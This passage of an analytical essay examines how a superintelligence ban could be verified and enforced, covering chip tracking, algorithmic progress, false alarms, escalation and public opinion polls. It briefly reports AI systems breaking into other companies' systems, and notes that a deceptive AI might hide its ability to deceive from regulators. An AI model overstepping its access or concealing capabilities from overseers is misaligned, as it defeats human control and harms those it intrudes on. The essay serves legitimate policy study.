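| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Hard to tell from other buildings |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No distinguishing feature |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not estimated |

The times and deadlines come from MIRI's staged plan for finding chips, and the last column from Koopmanschap and Barten. The deadlines roughly match the times, so if every stage went to plan, the authorities would register most clusters at about the point when those clusters could first break the limit.

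Hidden facilities would undermine this schedule. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. One with 10,000 would pass the limit in little more than a day. They think investigators using public information would fail to trace roughly a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. MIRI's team estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

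The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images. In that analysis, a computer program recognised every data centre in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but they do not publish their results.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of buildings, because a developer might spread one training run over several sites of about 5,000 chips each, and roughly 500 existing data centres already draw more than 10 megawatts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that scattered training weakens some ways of finding hidden clusters, but that whistleblowers and custody records for each chip could still work. Monitoring one small country would be easier for a guarantor than monitoring the whole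 world under a treaty. If the ten million import all their chips, the guarantor could count them at the border and would have to search only for those that arrived earlier.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Counting chips helps only while a dangerous system needs a lot of them. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, after t years a developer needs 1/r^t of the original amount.

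The best-documented rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year (interval 1.8 to 5.3), and MIRI's team rounds the 2.8 to three.

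The table also includes two assumed faster rates for comparison. A factor of six is slightly above the top of the interval, and a factor of 16 is far outside it. There is some reason to consider faster rates, because Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, and developers also improve the later stages.

| Improvement per year | Fall in compute after five years | Compute that then matches 10^24 FLOP today | Time on a single H100 |
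|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 48 days |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP | 36 hours |
| 16 times | About a million times | 9.5 × 10^17 FLOP | 16 minutes |

Today the same job would take one H100 about 32 years. The last column assumes that the whole job fits on one chip, which may not be true, and nobody knows whether any of these rates would last for five years. Even within the measured interval, the fall over five years ranges from 20-fold at the slow end to 4,096-fold at the fast end.

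MIRI's draft does not regulate runs below 10^22 FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size would, after a little over four years, match a 10^24 FLOP run today, which the draft forbids. With a sixfold yearly gain it would take two years and seven months, and with a 16-fold gain only 20 months. A stricter initial limit would delay this somewhat. The strict limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a difference equal to a little more than six years of progress if efficiency triples each year.

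Algorithmic progress might be much slower under a ban. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training, so a cap on compute might also hold back better algorithms. But progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one design, the transformer, cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A compute limit that had worked for years could therefore become too high within months.

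If the guarantor kept lowering the limit to match, it would also have to reduce the size of cluster it allowed to go unmonitored. If that allowance fell to a third of its size each year, it would go from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years, and after that the guarantor would have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI's team doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try.

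### From data centres to notebooks

Nobody knows how little hardware a very capable AI might need, but the human brain gives a rough reference point. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, published by Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computation. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. One H100 chip runs at almost exactly that speed. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep up to 16 of them without telling the authorities.

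The estimate is of the computing power needed to run such a mind, and it assumes the right software, which no one has. It is also very uncertain. One of Carlsmith's methods, based on the signalling between neurons, gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, or from a hundredth of an H100 to about a hundred H100s.

The human brain also gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for training. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years performs about 10^24 operations, the level at which the treaty's ban begins. This comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because evolution did some of the work before birth. Still, MIRI's team point out that present AIs need far more data than people do to learn the same things, which suggests that much better training methods are possible.

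The number of sites to monitor would grow quickly as the limit fell. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is roughly the power used by 100 H100 chips. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as those smaller data centres, so power bills alone would identify very few of the data centres.

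An enforcer could try to stop algorithms from improving so that it had fewer machines to watch, but it would then have to monitor research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two leading AI models with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers need many more chips to prove that an idea works at full scale, though, which makes them easier to detect at that stage.

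Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance. Some are fairly ordinary, such as rewards for whistleblowers, warrants and full-time auditors at AI companies. Others would intrude much more on researchers' working lives. These include monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication, lie detectors, and sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project. Scher does not endorse them all, and expects closer study to show that some are undesirable.

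The number of people the guarantor would need to watch depends on how rare the necessary skill is. MIRI's team estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and that perhaps tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A proportional share for the country of ten million would be about six people in the first group, about 90 in the second, and well over ten thousand in the third. Six scientists could probably agree to regular interviews, but watching the third group would cover much of the country's technical profession, including many people who had never thought of building a rival.

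A research ban could help the enforcer a great deal. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, which nobody has established, a tenth of the effort would reduce the 243-fold fall over five years to less than twofold. A compute limit set at the start would then hold for a long time. This is the strongest practical case for a research ban, though it would intrude on far more people than a limit on data centres.

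Scher assumes that almost everybody stops, but a protected zone would not be isolated. If the guarantor or other societies kept improving their AIs, their methods would leak into the zone through news, software and products, and progress there might not slow much even if local scientists stopped publishing. The guarantor would have to keep its own discoveries from the people it protects or expect the limit to weaken.

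Scher also expects AIs to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time any such agreement exists. AIs are harder to find than human researchers because anyone can copy them, and small ones run on ordinary computers. But people object less to monitoring AIs than to reading a colleague's mail, so if AIs did most of the research, the guarantor might not need to inspect scientists' notebooks.

### A thousand false alarms

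Suppose that an enforcer watches a million AI projects, ten of which break the rules. Its detector catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful projects. (All these figures are invented.) On average it flags

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 violations

and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 lawful projects.

About 99 of every 100 alarms are false, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of the lawful projects it examines. If the enforcer used the same detector to watch only 1,000 data centres, it would see about one false alarm. Lowering the compute limit multiplies false alarms because it brings many more lawful projects under monitoring, while the number of real violations may hardly change.

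A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would clear all but one of the thousand lawful projects and still flag 9.8 of the violations, so about 91% of the projects still flagged would be violations. But the two checks might well make the same mistakes. The software could mistake a broad medical model for a rival superintelligence, and an inspector reading the model's code could then do the same, since both would be looking for signs of general ability.

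Missed violations may worry a guarantor more. With 99% detection, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one of the ten projects escapes the first check. Reducing that chance to 1% would require catching 99.9% of violations. An enforcer can usually catch more offenders by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but if that raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the detector would flag 10,000 lawful projects. A guarantor that believed one successful rival could destroy every zone would probably accept those false alarms, despite the burden on people with lawful projects.

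The burden of false alarms would depend on how the guarantor responded to them. A thousand false alarms across 300 zones come to three or four per zone, well below the 20 inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in each country. A university could tolerate a visit every few years. But if each alarm closed a laboratory, the guarantor would shut down about a hundred lawful projects for every real violation.

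### What a superintelligent enforcer would change

MIRI's team chose strict limits because human enforcers cannot tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system. A guarantor might be able to. It could study the university's training code and predict the result, or let the scientists finish and then test the system before anyone used it. It could then limit what an AI can do instead of how much compute the university has, so the university would no longer lose compute every year because algorithms had improved elsewhere. A faster response would also give the guarantor more time to decide. In the earlier example of breakout time, it needed a month to shut a project down. If it could do so in an hour, it could wait almost a month longer before deciding.

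MIRI's plan is meant to stop training before anybody has built a dangerous AI. A ban would be harder to enforce in one respect if a guarantor superintelligence already existed, because people in the zone might obtain a rival by copying an existing superintelligence, with no large training run to detect. MIRI's team thinks it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check what people do with an existing one. The guarantor would therefore have to monitor how the zone's hospitals and offices used their AIs, as well as what the university trained.

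Monitoring could become less obtrusive. Scher describes an AI that reads a company's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules, so that no human inspector learns trade secrets. A guarantor could check laboratory records in the same way and spare scientists the interviews and lie detectors. But even a superintelligence would have to infer a hidden project from purchases, electricity use and messages, much as Goertzel's AI Nanny depended on worldwide surveillance. People might also censor themselves, as Japanese physicists did under the occupation, and perhaps more so if they could not tell what the guarantor was reading.

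A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes. If its false alarm rate were a thousand times lower than in the example, it would wrongly flag one project in a million instead of one in a thousand. But even a perfect detector would enforce a badly drawn rule. For example, whether a medical AI with wide abilities counts as a rival depends on where somebody drew the line.

The people in the zone could check part of the guarantor's record. If it announced each alarm before acting, human inspectors could visit the site, see whether there was a forbidden project and publish the share of alarms that were false. They could not count the violations the guarantor had missed, so they could not test a claim that hidden projects were common and that it needed to watch more.

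### Who should do the enforcing

The zone's own police would be the gentlest choice for a self-governing people. They need warrants, speak the language, and answer to courts and a parliament that voters can replace. MIRI's draft also gives much of the work to national authorities, because they can demand sales records, question technicians and search buildings. National authorities are weakest when their own government is the offender. The parliament that approved the university's budget would have to send officers to close the laboratory, and the country would lose the project while most of the gain in safety went to its neighbours. Parliament might instead tell the police not to investigate.

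A joint inspectorate would have less reason to ignore violations. Scher thinks international bodies may be needed to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Under MIRI's draft, the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both accept the inspectors, and a researcher's own government may monitor interviews. Inspectors for a zone might come from the zone itself, other zones and the guarantor.

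The main risk with a human inspection body is that it would do too little. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which the host may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Human inspectors might also be unable to understand an advanced AI without the guarantor's help, which would leave them with little real independence.

The guarantor could act fastest, and nobody in the zone could bribe or intimidate it. But it would be investigator, judge and police at once. Citizens would have nobody to appeal to, even when its decisions were correct, and people who never took part in enforcement would lose the skill to judge whether enforcement was necessary.

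The three could also work in sequence, with the police acting first, the inspectorate checking their work, and the guarantor stepping in only if both failed. The guarantor would have to keep watching to know whether they had failed, so it would intervene less often but know just as much about people. The arrangement would still be worth having, because most disputes would end in a local court or an inspector's report, where the scientists could argue back.

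### From a warning to force

A system that produces many false alarms needs mild first responses. The responses in MIRI's draft escalate from a request for clarification to an inspection, then to closer monitoring, the loss of chips, sanctions and finally Protective Actions. A guarantor could follow a similar sequence, adding a temporary shutdown near the start.

| Response | When to use it | Cost to the innocent |
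|---|---|---|
| Question or warning | After a single alarm | Some paperwork |
| Inspection | The answer leaves doubt | Disruption and lost privacy |
| Temporary shutdown | Inspectors cannot rule out a violation, or there is no time to look | Lost working time |
| Closer monitoring or removal of chips | Independent checks confirm a violation | The project itself |
| Sanctions on the zone | Its government protects the project | Hardship for people with no part in it |
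| Force against the facility | Everything else has failed or would come too late | Possibly lives |

In the million-project example, only about 1% of projects that set off a single alarm are guilty, which is enough to justify questioning a project but hardly enough to justify closing it. Of the projects that a second independent check also flags, 91% are guilty, and after a third the figure is above 99.9%. The enforcer could therefore require another independent check before each step that it cannot undo.

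Sometimes there would be no time to inspect a site before acting. MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it. If the treaty's council then orders an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. This takes about six days even if the council decides at once, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the limit in 28 hours. The draft makes an exception for emergencies, but an enforcer is most likely to mistake a false alarm for a real one when it has to act quickly.

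An early shutdown that the enforcer can reverse reduces this problem. If the guarantor could switch off the university's chips remotely within minutes, it could stop the run first and hear the scientists' case afterwards, and a mistake would delay them by a few days. MIRI's draft describes chips with built-in remote deactivation, but MIRI's team, drawing on earlier work, think a secure version would take two to five years to develop. A guarantor might manage it sooner. The power would need a strict time limit. Otherwise the guarantor could renew a temporary shutdown indefinitely without having to prove anything.

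A guarantor may be wrong to try sanctions before force. Human governments do so because bombing another country can start a war. A guarantor with an overwhelming lead would have little to fear from a war, and disabling one computer would hurt fewer people than cutting off medicine to ten million, so precise force could be more humane. But fear of retaliation also helps restrain states, and a guarantor that could act without risk to itself would need some other reason to be patient.

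Under MIRI's draft, the council would review every Protective Action and could respond if the action was unnecessary or disproportionate. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and its decisions would generally need both, so either could apparently block a ruling against itself. A guarantor's use of force would have the same problem, but worse. If it destroyed the university's computers and the alarm turned out to be false, a human inspectorate could publish the finding, but the laboratory would be rebuilt only if the guarantor agreed.

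## What publics and governments now say about limits on superintelligence

A ban needs fewer inspections and less force when most people want it. Nobody can poll the citizens of a protected zone, but since late 2025 pollsters and politicians have asked many people whether anyone should build a superintelligence. The answers help test whether people would accept a ban and whether they regard advanced AI as part of governing themselves.

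### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and once the plan has "strong public buy-in". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter. The total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

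The Statement does not name anyone to decide whether either condition has been met. If "public" means the whole world, ten million people could unanimously want a superintelligence and still have to wait for everyone else. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the Statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, it is closer to a requirement for safety approval than to a permanent ban.

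The signatories also object to the first superintelligence, which in a guarded world would be the guarantor, so their signatures do not support letting one superintelligence exist and forbid the rest. If a guarantor somehow met both conditions, the Statement would give no reason to stop the university from building a second system that also met them.

### How the question changes the answer

The institute released a US poll together with the Statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%,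 but his claim goes too far, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want their own country to get there first.

Pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AIs had broken into other companies' systems. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported a survey by Data for Progress, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported the US results of a Public First survey for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) gave respondents more options than stopping or continuing AI development.

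| Survey | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI for a time and prohibiting superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, in Blaze Media | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Four options on pace | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
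| CBS News, with YouGov | 2,051 US adults | Pace of development | Most would slow down, very few would stop |

Support for a halt was highest when respondents had no middle option. The Data for Progress question combined two measures, so a voter who wanted only the temporary pause may well have said yes to the permanent ban too. But the other polls probably understate support for a ban on superintelligence, because their questions were about AI development in general. A person could want better medical AI next year and still never want a machine that outthinks everyone. A majority in the United States probably supports a permanent ban, but its size is uncertain. In the Data for Progress survey, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were in favour.

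A less prominent poll, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), also found that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, though the question did not cover whether they would mind a government doing it. Many people already wanted more AI regulation before the summer's incidents. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), conducted before then, 65% of 1,330 respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or about the right amount.

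Not everyone who fears AI supports pausing it. In the Public First survey, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk and did not choose a pause. Answers were similar in the other five countries surveyed (Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France). Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, states that 45% to 51% of people in each of the six countries thought AI was already advanced enough to need a pause, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue because of the benefits.

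### Rivals abroad and control at home

The same surveys give some support to the second claim, that people see advanced AI as part of self-rule. Most respondents told CBS News that the United States must develop AI faster than China, although most also wanted development to slow down. Those two wishes are compatible only if China slows down too. In the Public First survey, nearly half of Trump's voters thought their country should not fall behind others in AI, even if keeping the lead meant taking risks. An American who would accept a worldwide limit might therefore reject one that applied only to Americans, and a zone's citizens might feel the same about a ban that exempted its enforcer.

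Large majorities want people to stay in charge of AI, which is a difficulty for any guarantor. An AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. In a survey by the coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77% of voters preferred that people decide what to delegate and be able to understand and stop the systems they use, while 11% preferred giving AI more independence for the sake of speed and scale. In the same survey, 85% agreed that humans should have the authority and capacity to override AI systems. Respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and the coalition wanted this result, so the 77% who turned down an explicit alternative are better evidence than the 85%.

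A guarantor that people could switch off would satisfy these respondents, but it might not be able to protect anyone. Most of them were presumably thinking of chatbots and company software, and some might accept a machine they couldn't switch off if it had prevented a war. Still, their answers don't support the expectation that the public would welcome a ban no matter what enforced it.

A Quinnipiac University poll found that more Americans worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The worry about misuse favours a limit on what anyone may build, but the distrust would count against a guarantor built by one of those companies.

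None of these questions describes a ban enforced by an AI or a foreign power. When the enforcer is clear, it is the respondent's own government. A pollster could test how much this matters by randomly assigning 2,000 people to three groups and describing the same ban to each, with the enforcer being their own government for one group, a foreign power for another and a superintelligence for the third. With about 667 people in each group, a difference in support of more than roughly five percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. Support might well fall by much more than that if the enforcer were a foreign power or a superintelligence, and the drop would measure how much people object to the enforcer rather than to the rule.

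### A permanent ban, a treaty or a delay

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

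The scope of the proposed ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition required a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. The university's medical AI would be more likely to be allowed under the later wording, since it might match doctors without surpassing people at most other things. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. A guarantor would have that capability by design, so the department would have to supervise its destruction.

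The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This capability ceiling tests behaviour instead of compute, so it would avoid some of the problems with compute limits, which better algorithms undermine. But the department would have to show that a system could deceive people, and a system good at deception might hide the ability.

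Sen. Bernie Sanders defends the ban as a form of self-government. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, he argues that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", rather than a few technology owners. A people can thus cite self-rule as a reason to forbid superintelligence as well as to build it. Yet his plan would also affect people who cannot vote for him. It would commit the United States to using international agreements, and policies such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, which could cut off a foreign university's supply of chips.

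Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to ban superintelligence, saying a ban could not wait until 2027.

Others want governments to act together, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes. The campaigner Andrea Miotti made the general case in an opinion article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that in the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Governments could sign on to that principle without giving up any project.

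The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, a middle course between banning it and racing to build it. The plan recommends a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Axios' *First look* reports that several companies in several countries would scale up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six writers, wants AI companies to be transparent about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their work. He told Axios that delay would give society time to prepare.

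Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill resembles a guarantor's permanent ban. If other countries copied it, the ten million's scientists would never be allowed to build a superintelligence. The Statement would let them build one once its two conditions held. The 2040 plan aims to spread power across more companies and countries, so the scientists might get a share in a superintelligence.

### Trump, Xi and the word "superintelligence"

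Trump also appeals to self-rule in opposing outside limits. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he has since declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

His statements are hard to compare with the Sanders bill because he uses "superintelligence" differently. He told the UN that US documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. So when he promised to "only encourage superintelligence", he may have meant AI in general. Either way, his objection would apply to a ban enforced from abroad.

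Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems (VOA, 2026). In September, officials had discussed a mechanism for reporting serious incidents, but it was not yet working. After the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

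The agreement Bessent described leaves both countries free to build a superintelligence, and because it is unwritten, neither side has much to verify. Taken seriously, though, it would rule out handing a country's defence entirely to a guarantor. Both governments would apparently refuse that condition, which every protected zone has to accept.

### When another country controls the chips

Export controls are the closest example today of one power keeping others from advanced AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, saying that China could use them for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. China complained to the World Trade Organization that December, and its commerce ministry accused Washington of stretching national security to justify protectionism. In 2023 China began to require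 licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2024 it set up a third state fund for its chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, to China in 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain whether its chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying them. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. An enforcer would want to be able to shut chips down remotely, but the Chinese reaction suggests that a society with any alternative would refuse to run its hospitals on such chips.

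Some of this effort would have happened anyway. In 2015 China set a target for making more of its own chips, and in 2017 it announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the controls strengthened the case for the policy, and they slowed China without stopping it. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. But six months later DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. A guarantor with a large lead could prevent that kind of catching up, but it should expect the same resentment.

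China says publicly that access to AI should not depend on the choice of a few. The United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration in November to protect their AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The group, called Pax Silica, began in 2025 to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance that suppliers could use as leverage. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Both sides fear depending on someone who can cut them off, but they have responded with opposite policies.

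Smaller countries share that fear, and many now have programmes for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data or computers under national control. India's government approved a mission in 2024 whose aims include technological self-reliance, and later chose a local company, Sarvam, to build a model for Indian languages. South Korea picked five teams in 2025 to develop a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading foreign ones. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, wanted to sell governments chips and had been telling them that every country should produce its own intelligence.

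Switzerland, with about nine million people, comes closest to the country of ten million. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, to give the public a system that anyone could inspect. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in MIRI's draft. A limit that strict would already forbid a model that a small democracy built for its own citizens, even though Apertus is far from rivalling the leading models.

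Governments treat some control over AI as part of running a country, and their spending on it is better evidence of this than a survey answer. Most have modest aims. The Swiss trained their model on Nvidia's chips, and India and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, so all three accept dependence on some suppliers in order to have a say over the systems their schools and offices use. Their conduct supports a people's claim to a capable AI of its own, but it gives little support to a claim to a superintelligence.

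### Opinion under an actual guarantor

No superintelligence is known to exist, so the survey respondents and governments were judging limits that humans would place on themselves or each other. People living under a guarantor would see the danger people fear now differently. After fifty quiet years, a zone's scientists might conclude that a superintelligence can be safe. That would seem to meet the Statement's first condition, but it would not weaken the guarantor's own reason for the ban.

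If a tolerated AI in one zone killed people in another, support for a ban would probably jump, even among citizens who had resented the ban. Recent events are a weak guide to the size of that jump, because nobody died in the summer's break-ins. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September 2026, despite those break-ins.

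Survey respondents also don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should wait does not have to watch a relative die of a disease that a neighbouring society can cure. The citizens of a zone might face that choice every year, so the most comparable present-day opinions would come from people whom others have already cut off from a technology. The surveys here cover the United States and five other rich Western countries, most of which can buy whatever chips they like. Opinion in China, which is subject to the chip controls, would be better evidence of how the ten million might feel.
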